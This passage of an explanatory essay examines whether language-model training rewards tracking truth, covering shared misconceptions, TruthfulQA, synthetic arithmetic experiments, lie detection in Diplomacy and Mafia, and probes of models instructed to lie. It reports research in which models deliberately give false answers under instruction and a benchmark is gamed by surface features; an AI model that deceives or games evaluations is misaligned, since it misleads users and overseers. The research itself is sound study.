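An article contains about 24 such mentions, and a predictor has more information after many of them than after one. But judging from how much the rates of certain-false mentions vary between articles, even having each article's exact rate would reduce the predictor's loss by only on the order of 0.01 bits per mention.

A more basic problem is that the labels describe whether an event happens according to the text, not whether the text is true. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the label behind "certain-false" as an event that is certain not to happen or not to have happened, and annotators had to judge this from the text alone. In one example, a driver applied the brakes but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false because the driver didn't stop, though the sentence may be true. If an article wrongly stated that a battle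 took place, the annotators would have labeled the battle certain-true.

The annotation rules also make false assertions harder to find. When an article presents an event as the view of someone in it, the annotators label the event as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues kept only events labeled as certain, so they discarded many of the claims that an article attributes to someone else.

The texts come from an older dataset, *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which consists of the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about major events. Ravfogel and colleagues incorrectly describe them as news articles, including in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. About a third of the articles are about military conflicts, and others are about hurricanes, attacks and concert tours. An article about a canceled tour or a failed siege will naturally mention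 several things that did not happen, which could produce the clustering even if no author was wrong.

MAVEN-FACT therefore provides no evidence for or against the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. The hypothesis is still plausible, since people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, and some publications check facts while others don't. Measuring the effect would require a representative sample of texts with several claims each, all checked against outside sources. The result could be smaller than 0.0003 bits or much larger.

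### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues had already proposed in 2023 that models group authors by reliability. They suggested that authors who tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn these features as a "truthful persona", recognize it in a prefix, and continue the text truthfully. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a way to quantify this one, but their texts don't differ in style, so the network can only recognize a truthful text by its claims.

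Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model trained to follow instructions. They first looked at the model's activations while it read a question from TruthfulQA, before it began to answer. A linear probe on these activations could predict better than chance whether the answer would be true, but not very reliably. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%.

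Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of true answers to TruthfulQA questions. On 164 other questions, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge. Human judges were stricter but found a similar increase, from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the share to 10%, according to the automated judge. Since the training answers gave no information about the other questions, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had changed which persona the model adopted. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which also suggests that the model was selecting from things it already knew.

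Practice at answering questions does not explain the increase. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same amount of data from two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, the share of true answers was 24% and 38%, no better than before. But the model may have picked up on a peculiarity of TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from a different collection, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering the share to 31%.

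A second set of experiments used the artificial arithmetic described earlier, with a true and a false interpretation of every operator. In one version of the training data, two authors used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. When the data contained a consistently truthful group, probes trained on half the operators were better at predicting whether the network would answer truthfully on the other half. Without such a group, the probes' results varied widely.

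The researchers also tested whether the network would extend an author's habits to operators it had not seen that author use. When the training data contained groups of authors who were consistently right or wrong, the network completed equations truthfully for truthful authors and falsely for untruthful ones. Without such groups, it gave mostly false answers even for the most truthful of the new authors, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about that operator. So the network predicted that authors who agreed on some operators would agree on the rest, and did not generally favor an operator's true interpretation.

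### What "true" means in these experiments

Neither line of work shows that a model compares claims with the world. Ravfogel and colleagues state that in their set-up, the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with a given subject. Their network memorizes these frequent answers and compares each text with them. If most of the training text claimed that antibiotics kill viruses, the same mechanism would treat a correct textbook as false on that point and make the network less confident in the textbook's next claim.

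Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field accept. A model that groups authors could in principle learn the experts' answer even when the majority of people are wrong. Textbook authors agree with other people on most questions, such as the capital of France, so a model could identify them as a generally reliable group and learn what they write about antibiotics. But as with Dawid and Skene's method, an error shared by the whole group will look like the truth.

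In the arithmetic experiments, "true" isn't even tied to expert opinion. The researchers chose at random which interpretation of each operator to call true. If they had swapped "true" and "false" throughout, the training text and the network would have been exactly the same.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' texts, truth differs from falsehood only in being more common and more consistent. A subject's correct attribute is always the same, while its false ones are random. Falsehoods that follow a consistent rule, like those in Krestnikov's experiment, are as consistent as the truth.

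## Errors that many authors share

Suppose that 40% of people who name Australia's capital write "Canberra". If the other 60% split evenly among six wrong cities, "Canberra" is still the most common answer. If they all write "Sydney", that is the most common answer. An ideal predictor gives "Canberra" a probability of 40% in both cases, because that is how often people write it. But someone who always takes the predictor's most probable answer will be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

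The loss does not penalize the shared mistake, and text is easier to predict when people make the same mistake than when they make different ones. Even an ideal predictor has a loss of 2.52 bits per answer when the errors are spread over six cities, compared with 0.97 bits when everyone who is wrong writes "Sydney".

### Errors that cancel out

A chess model can outplay every player it learned to imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The networks saw only the moves and the result, never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

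The outcome depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model's probabilities turn into choices. At temperature 1, the model chooses each option as often as its probability indicates. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At temperature 1, neither surpassed the players it had learned from.

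Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its sources if each source is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Choosing the most probable move instead works like a majority vote. Weak players often find a reasonable move, and their occasional blunders differ, so no single blunder gets many votes. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

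The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the weaker players' games. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, the stronger players' remaining mistakes are ones they tend to share.

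The network cannot simply tally the moves that players made in each position, because almost every game is unique after about move 15. It has to predict what players would do in positions absent from its training data. Even so, it ranks a good move first only if that is the move people are most likely to play.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect for factual claims. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew some of them. Where an expert didn't know a fact, the researchers substituted a random person or place of the right type for the correct answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs generated from these experts' answers. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature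 zero. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 were spread across many different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, in which case voting fails. As a remedy, they propose that people write more about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so that each averages 70%. If they write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them is also right 70% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, even at temperature 1 and whether or not their errors are shared.

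The researchers tested this with experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about their own topics, the model became almost perfect. But the simulation drew each expert's errors separately, so it included no misconception that many experts held. The researchers also assumed that people write less about topics they get wrong, which is doubtful for a forum where people with colds recommend antibiotics to each other.

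### Misconceptions in human text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on errors that people share. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. GPT-3 got 1241 × 123 wrong because it had not learned its training text well enough, so better training should help. But better training on the same text might produce more imitative falsehoods, such as GPT-3's claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis.

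The results at the time fitted this account. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model only repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

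The mirror example also shows a weakness in the comparison. Lin and colleagues counted evasive and irrelevant answers as true, so a small model could score well by saying nothing useful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not evade the question.

The researchers' choice of questions may also have exaggerated the trend. They discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them. This put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage, but it does not directly explain why larger models in other families also did worse. Unusual wording is not a good explanation either, because larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception.

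The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with two answers per question. Evans and colleagues report that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable, and they estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was close to human performance.

These scores do not show that better next-token prediction solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an assistant, so its score also reflects post-training. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model before and after post-training. Post-training can have a large effect. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Alpaca on a small set of true answers nearly doubled the share of other TruthfulQA questions that it answered truthfully. Models trained after 2021 may also have had the questions and answers in their web training data.

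High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA may not require knowing the facts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The new version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the Cover* finds that six surface features, including an answer's length and its use of negation, still help distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

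### A controlled comparison

With natural text, it is hard to tell whether a model repeats a falsehood because the falsehood is common or because it is consistent. Krestnikov separated these explanations using 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

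Krestnikov measured how the network divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

Copying frequencies would give 50%. Against random errors, the 86-million-parameter network reached 59.0%, and a network of the same size reached a similar 59.4% on a separately generated corpus. Against the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8% overall and 49.3% on problems where both solutions were equally long.

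Most earlier studies instead used a pairwise score, the percentage of problems where the model finds the correct answer more probable than one particular wrong answer. This score exaggerates the preference for truth when a problem has several possible wrong answers. Suppose a network gives the correct solution 50% probability and divides the other 50% evenly among 12 wrong solutions. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison, although the network is as likely to produce a wrong solution as the correct one. In Krestnikov's largest network in this series, the pairwise score was 87.4%, about 37 points above chance, while the correct answer's share of the probability was only 9 points above chance.

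Because probability is divided among many errors, a chess network can also outplay weak players at low temperature. A model may be no more likely to give a true answer when it samples than the authors it was trained on, yet be right every time it gives its most probable answer. Krestnikov saw some of this effect when his networks wrote out solutions by choosing the most probable character at each step. The 86-million-parameter networks solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

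The pairwise score had misled Krestnikov himself. The first version of his paper argued that networks favor the truth because it is easier to compress, and its main evidence came from adding more false rules. When he went from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, the pairwise score of his smallest network rose from 47% to 79%. In the current revision, he reports that the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong answers. He also withdrew the claims that the preference for truth appears at every size and that networks favor consistent falsehoods because they are simpler.

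In a further experiment, he varied how predictable the errors were. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which. A network could therefore learn which mistake to expect. In harder versions, the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits. He trained networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems:

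| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, a pattern no network learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From three digits (418M and 474M only) | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits (418M and 474M only) | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

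The correct answer had an advantage only when the network could not predict the error. The low figures for the one-digit pattern are harder to interpret, because the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer that fit the pattern. In the 474-million-parameter networks, the correct answer had 65% of the two answers' combined probability. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers. The networks may have shifted toward the false pattern, or their predictions for multiplication may just have been less certain. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the networks.

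### When the error is more common than the truth

A consistent falsehood can compete with the truth even when it is not more common in the training data, and networks favor it when it is. Krestnikov trained networks with 3.5 million parameters on corpora in which 60% of solutions followed the false rule. The networks gave the false solution more probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. With 80% false solutions, this rose to 90%. The pairwise score is reliable here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution, but it does not measure how much probability the false solution got. A network that matched frequencies perfectly would favor the more common solution in every pair.

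Random errors mislead the networks much less than shared errors do, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter networks gave it 36%. With two random errors for every correct solution, they gave it 45%, while copying frequencies would give it 33%.

Krestnikov also tested consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. He took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of real and altered text, the networks gave the real paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of new pairs. The altered text describes a coherent but fictional world, and nothing in the training text marked it as the wrong version.

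All of these results warrant caution. They come from a preprint by a single author, and even its largest networks are small and saw less than half of their artificial training text. The architecture may matter, since a 413-million-parameter network of an older design showed almost no preference for the truth over random errors. The one exception among the consistent falsehoods was a rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. With that rule, the 86-million-parameter networks gave the correct solution 55.6%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

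His corpora also lack clues that real text provides. Correct and incorrect solutions look alike and have no named sources, so a network cannot learn that some authors are more reliable than others.

### What is true and what sounds true

Large models are trained on much more varied text, and they still do not reliably separate truth from plausibility. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Each prompt began with obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label a claim whose truth and plausibility conflict. These claims were 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs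 are reptiles.

The models' scores rose and fell repeatedly during training, even though the training loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. If the models had steadily learned to separate truth from plausibility, their scores should have improved throughout. The swings also appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting correct answers, so small changes around a threshold don't fully explain them.

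Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. They observed similar swings in several other tests, and larger models generalized more often. But they have not directly identified two competing mechanisms for truth and plausibility.

A falling score could also mean that the model's prediction about the author has changed, even if the model still encodes the fact. In the obvious examples, labeling by what is true and labeling by what sounds true give the same answers, so the prompt doesn't show which rule its author follows. Even a model that encodes the facts about Mercury has to predict whether this author knows them. A general shift toward answering "True" would also raise the score on surprising truths and lower it on misconceptions. To rule out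 these explanations, researchers could include a few surprising truths among the labeled examples, which would show that the author labels by the facts.

The stable loss suggests that a model predicts the next token about equally well whether it uses truth or plausibility. For most claims, what is true is also what sounds true, and where the two differ, many authors write what sounds true.

### What could break a shared error

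Text from more authors who repeat the same mistake cannot expose it, because combining authors' claims helps only when their errors are at least partly independent. Evidence of the mistake has to come from text that it did not influence.

A shared error might still hurt prediction if it conflicts with other claims. If antibiotics killed viruses, trials should find that they shorten colds, so a predictor that relied on this misconception would predict those results badly. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding steps to his false-rule problems that checked the results against other areas of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairs in the smallest networks and 60.5% in the largest, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without the checks. This evidence is promising but weak, because he measured only the pairwise score for this experiment.

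A model could also work out the correct answer from facts that the error doesn't affect. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine facts when no single expert knows all of them. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. But the experts in this experiment made no mistakes, so the model never had to reject a false answer it had read.

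Measurements are a more direct check because their results do not depend on what most people believe. Astronomers who time Mercury's rotation get the same figure even if most people expect a different one. If that figure helps predict later observations, training rewards a model for learning it even when popular writing contradicts it.

The model would still predict the error where people write it. Tracking the fact about antibiotics lowers its loss on the trial reports, and tracking the misconception lowers its loss on the forum, so it needs to track both to predict both sources well.

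## Lies and persuasion

Unlike a forum user who sincerely repeats a misconception, a liar writes something they don't believe and has to choose it with the truth in mind. The liar avoids details that would reveal the truth and keeps the story consistent with what the audience can check. If someone exposes the lie later in the same document, the truth also appears in the text. So it seems that a model can predict liars well only if it represents what they hide.

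In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that a program that only predicts words could still be sensitive to truth. They compare it to an investor who cares only about returns but still benefits from accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking the truth could likewise help the program predict the next token. They add that some situations provide little or no pressure to form accurate beliefs, so whether a model does is mostly an empirical question.

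People who deceive others may also make true statements, as Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero note in *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), and a deceptive text can consist mostly of such statements. The pressure from lies may therefore be weaker than it seems.

### A company that hides a loss

Suppose a company earned $25 million from its main business but lost $40 million on a new factory in Spain. The finance director knows this and has left the factory out of the accounts. She writes to shareholders:

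"Revenue rose 8% to $310 million. Adjusted profit was $25 million. Our Spanish factory opened on schedule and is performing well. We are confident in our strategy."

A newspaper reprints the letter on its website and later adds an update: "The company has since admitted a loss of $40 million in Spain."

| Text | What determines it | Does knowing about the loss help predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 8% to $310 million" | Sales, which outsiders can check | Hardly |
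| "Adjusted" | The need for a measure that leaves out the loss | Yes |
| "$25 million" | The profit of the main business | Hardly, since readers expect a figure like this |
| "opened on schedule" | The choice to mention timing and not cost | A little |
| "is performing well" | What the director wants readers to believe | Hardly, since the director of a successful factory would write the same |
| "We are confident in our strategy" | The habits of people who write such letters | No |
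| "a loss of $40 million in Spain" | The hidden fact | Yes, a lot |

Some invented numbers show how much information about hidden losses can help a model predict the word "Adjusted". Suppose that one company in five is hiding a loss, that these companies write "Adjusted profit" 90% of the time, and that the others write it 40% of the time. Half of all letters then contain the word, so a model that cannot tell the companies apart has a prediction loss of 1 bit at that point. A model that can tell them apart averages 0.87 bits, which is 0.13 bits lower. After reading "Adjusted", a model should also raise its probability of a hidden loss from 20% to 36%, which helps it predict the update.

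A more skillful director would write "Adjusted" only as often as honest directors do, so knowing about the loss would no longer help predict that word. A perfect liar writes exactly what an honest person would write if the lie were true, which makes the whole letter equally probable whether or not there is a loss. The argument from deception therefore depends on liars leaving signs of the lie in their text or on someone exposing them.

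A model can predict the update more easily if it has information about the loss, but the letter contains no clue to the amount. The model would need to have learned the amount elsewhere, for example from a court filing in its training text.

### Four kinds of misleading text

Like other authors, liars can only write from what they believe. If nobody had told the finance director about the loss, she would have written an honest letter. Her evasive letter is evidence about the factory only because finance directors usually know about their company's losses.

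Lies about the future show the difference between modeling an author's beliefs and modeling the world, because the liar's intention can change. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a game in which France agreed to keep its armies out of Burgundy, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. The researchers conclude that players sometimes make a promise honestly and later decide to break it. Such a promise depends on what the player intended at the time, not on what happened next.

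Many people write misleading text without lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in his essay *On Bullshit* that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. Other people sincerely believe the false things they promote. Much of the wording in advertising and propaganda is so standard that a model can predict it without knowing anything about the product or the cause.

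| Kind of text | Example | What helps predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed lie | The director's letter about the factory | The hidden fact, the author's motive, and what readers can check |
| Bullshit | A salesperson who says whatever will close the sale | What the audience wants to hear |
| Sincere persuasion | A believer's recommendation of a useless remedy | The author's belief, and whatever caused it |
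| Stock phrases | "Satisfaction guaranteed" | How often such phrases occur in this kind of text |

A single advertisement can contain all four. Facts constrain even an author who doesn't care about them, if someone is likely to check. A seller who doesn't care whether a vacuum cleaner is "revolutionary" will usually give its correct weight, because a buyer can put it on a scale. But predicting that weight rewards a model for knowing what the audience can find out, whereas the argument from deception was that prediction rewards knowing what the audience can't.

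### Detecting lies from text

If lying leaves traces in text, it should be detectable. Knowing that an author is lying can help a model predict a statement only as much as the statement reveals that the author is lying, because mutual information is symmetric.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 automated lie detectors on 97 datasets. Their average accuracy was 74.4% with equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements. People who code statements by hand using established methods reach about 70%, and people without such methods often do no better than chance.

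More advanced language models have not improved lie detection much. In an analysis by Loconte and colleagues that adjusted for other differences between studies, transformers fine-tuned to detect lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, were 1.2 points less accurate. They searched for studies in March 2025, so their results don't cover newer models.

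Some of the detectors' success may come from telling groups of writers apart rather than detecting lies. In the most frequently reused datasets, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested a detector on a dataset it had not been trained on. In some studies, detectors that worked on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify.

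Language models also confuse lies with falsehoods. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined how a Mistral model explained its mistakes. The model often classified false statements as truthful if they were plausible or confidently worded. When it accused a truthful author of deception, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science, which is a reason to think the author is wrong but not that the author is lying.

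### Games with hidden roles

Games provide better data because the organizers know who is lying. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. Each night the mafia eliminates a bystander, and each day all the players discuss who the mafia are and vote to eliminate someone. The game is a favorable case for the argument from deception because the mafia always know the truth they are hiding.

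Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 people and analyzed 44 games. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict each message from the earlier conversation and the speaker's role. To guess a player's role, they calculated how probable the player's messages were if the player was in the mafia and if the player was a bystander, and compared the two:

P(mafia | messages) ∝ P(mafia) × Πᵢ P(messageᵢ | earlier conversation, mafia)

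This tests whether the hidden role affects the model's predictions. In five games held back for testing, 39 players wrote at least one message, and 10 of them were in the mafia. The 10 players the model rated most suspicious included 5 mafia members, compared with the 2.6 expected from guessing. Its overall accuracy was 74%, the same as labeling everyone a bystander.

The model seems to have relied on habits of speech. In a sample of games, mafia members suggested eliminating someone twice as often as bystanders did and never expressed confusion. The model gave one bystander who often mentioned other players a 98% probability of being in the mafia.

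Newer models also do somewhat better than chance. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, transcripts of 28 of these games with the players' roles removed and asked it to name the two mafia members after each day of play. It named at least one correctly 58.6% of the time and both 12.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% and 2.6% for random guesses. It did better after three days than after one, and it cited votes and accusations as well as wording in its explanations.

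Practice also affects how well a reader detects lies. In 51 Werewolf games that *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) used as a test, people correctly judged which side another player was on 76.1% of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 68.1% of the time. Some models that the researchers had trained on the game did better than people. The text of a game therefore contains more information about who is lying than an untrained reader extracts.

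In Diplomacy, researchers can also test whether knowing what a liar would gain helps to detect the lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used 12 games whose players had marked their own messages as true or lies. They first prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the lies in 1,000 messages. The prompt included a summary of the board and the moves that Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta, expected the sender to make. Llama called 45.5% of the messages lies. Only 9.5% of those were lies, barely more than the 8% among all 1,000 messages.

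The researchers then trained a detector that combined the text with three numbers from Cicero's estimates of future rewards. Suppose player j proposes a joint plan to player i. Write âᵢ and âⱼ for the moves in the proposal, aᵢ for what i would otherwise do, and aⱼ for what j might do instead. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the two players' expected rewards, with i's move listed first, the three numbers are

bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

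switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The bait is what i gains by accepting if j is honest. The switch is what i loses if j breaks the agreement, and the edge is what j gains by fooling i. The detector flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. It missed the other 61 lies in the test set, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal to evaluate.

This is the best evidence here that modeling a liar's situation helps to identify lies. The comparison is uneven, though, because Wongkamjan and colleagues trained their detector on labeled lies but only prompted Llama. On a larger set of games, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the messages the detector flagged as lies. The detector also needed a program that already modeled the game. A model that learns only from text would have to infer what each player stood to gain.

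### Inside a model that is told to lie

A model could also keep track of the truth internally while writing a lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered honestly, when it lied as instructed, and when it was told to lie but failed to. A classifier could tell the three apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Failed lies looked like successful ones along the direction that separates honest answers from lies, so this direction seems to reflect the instruction. They looked like honest answers along the direction that separates successful from failed lies, so that direction seems to reflect what the model is about to answer. They resembled neither along the direction that separates true from false. The activations therefore contain information about the instruction and the answer, but these comparisons don't establish that the model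 keeps a separate record of the truth.

A model's internal representation of whether a statement is true is hard to tell apart from its representation of the answer it will give. The probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) predict whether a model will answer "True" or "False". If the model always lies when instructed to, a probe that predicts its answers under that instruction also predicts whether each statement is true, with the labels swapped. To distinguish the two, researchers have to train a probe on honest answers and test whether it still predicts which statements are true when the model lies.

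Some representations of truth do change with the speaker. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a role-play in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The representation of what was factual switched depending on which side the model was playing. The researchers attribute this to role-play and not to a change in what the model knows. Still, a representation that changes with the speaker does not mark the speaker's claims as false.

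In all three experiments, the prompt either told the model to lie or told it which side to take. A reader of the finance director's letter isn't told that she is lying, so a model predicting the letter would first have to suspect it.

### How much lies can matter

The share of lies in training text is hard to measure because that requires knowing what the authors believed. In the Diplomacy games, 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) were lies. Most other text probably contains fewer outright lies, since Diplomacy rewards betrayal. Advertising and propaganda may be more common than lies, but much of that text is sincere, indifferent to the truth, or made of stock phrases.

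If 5% of statements are lies, knowing which ones can save an ideal predictor at most 0.29 bits per statement, the binary entropy of 5%. A predictor that was only as accurate as the average detector in the meta-analysis, and equally accurate on truthful and deceptive statements, would have about 0.04 bits of information about whether the author is lying. For 100-word statements, these amounts are about 0.003 and 0.0004 bits per word. In Mafia, where a quarter of the players who speak are lying about their role and each writes about 37 words per game, the maximum is about 0.02 bits per word.

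These limits apply only to information about whether the author is lying. Information about the hidden fact itself can save many more bits if that fact later appears in the text. If the loss in the newspaper's update could have been any of 64 equally likely amounts, a model with information identifying the right one would save 6 bits on that number, about twenty times the maximum saving from information that the director had lied.

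## Corrections, rebuttals and settled disputes

The newspaper's update about the Spanish factory corrected a text that readers had already seen. Fact-checks, errata, retraction notices, peer reviews, code reviews and replies on question sites do the same, quoting or describing a claim and then explaining what is wrong with it. The director's letter gave no clue to the size of the loss, but in these documents the error is often visible in the text the model has already read. A model that can find the error can better predict the explanation that follows.

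### A bug and its fix

Suppose a beginner posts this Python function on a question site and writes that, for the prices 5, 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        s = s + prices[i]
    return s
```

Someone replies: "Your loop starts at 1, but Python numbers list items from 0, so you skip the first price. Use range(len(prices))."

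A predictor trained on working code gives a somewhat low probability to such a loop starting at 1, because most start at 0. The 1 could still be correct, for instance if the first item in the list were a heading. To determine whether it is, the predictor has to trace the program. The variable i takes the values 1 and 2, so the function adds 3 and 4 and leaves out the 5.

Suppose replies to posts like this one name one of eight equally common mistakes. A predictor that cannot identify which mistake the post contains has a loss of 3 bits when the reply names it. If 90% of replies name the real mistake and the rest name one of the other seven at random, a predictor that has identified the mistake has an average loss of 0.75 bits.

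The two predictors do about equally well on the rest of the reply, because "Your loop starts at 1" makes the repaired line easy to predict even for a predictor that hadn't identified the bug. If the reply had begun with the repaired line, the better predictor would have saved its 2.25 bits on that line instead.

In code review, where programmers check each other's changes, a predictor must predict whether the reviewer will object. Suppose that one change in five contains a bug, and that reviewers object to 70% of the changes with bugs and 10% of those without. A predictor that cannot detect bugs then has an average loss of 0.76 bits on the reviewer's decision, compared with 0.55 bits for one that can.

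A model can memorize the rebuttal to the claim that antibiotics kill viruses because people have written it so many times. It can't memorize the explanation of a bug in newly written code, so text about such bugs rewards a model for working out what is wrong.

### What the critic believes

A correction reflects what the critic believes, and critics make mistakes, so a predictor has to allow for their mistakes, as it does with the authors who were right 80% of the time. The reviewers in the example miss 30% of bugs. On the changes with bugs, a predictor that detects every bug but gives each one a 99% chance of drawing an objection has an average loss of 2.0 bits. A predictor that detects no bugs and gives every change a 22% chance of an objection has an average loss of 1.6 bits on the same changes.

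Critics also object to true claims. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an automated fact-checker on claims from the fact-checking website Snopes. The fact-checker classified 50 of 196 true claims as false and 49 of 252 false claims as true. When people read its mistaken defenses of false claims, they judged 42.0% of those claims correctly, compared with 59.6% in the control condition. A wrong correction can therefore change what readers believe, and so what they write later.

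Some corrections have to pass a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The beginner can run the repaired function and see whether it returns 12. If the beginner then marks the reply as the accepted answer, that is evidence that the fix worked. An argument about antibiotics on a health forum has no such test, and someone may get the last word only by being more patient.

### The same claim in different documents

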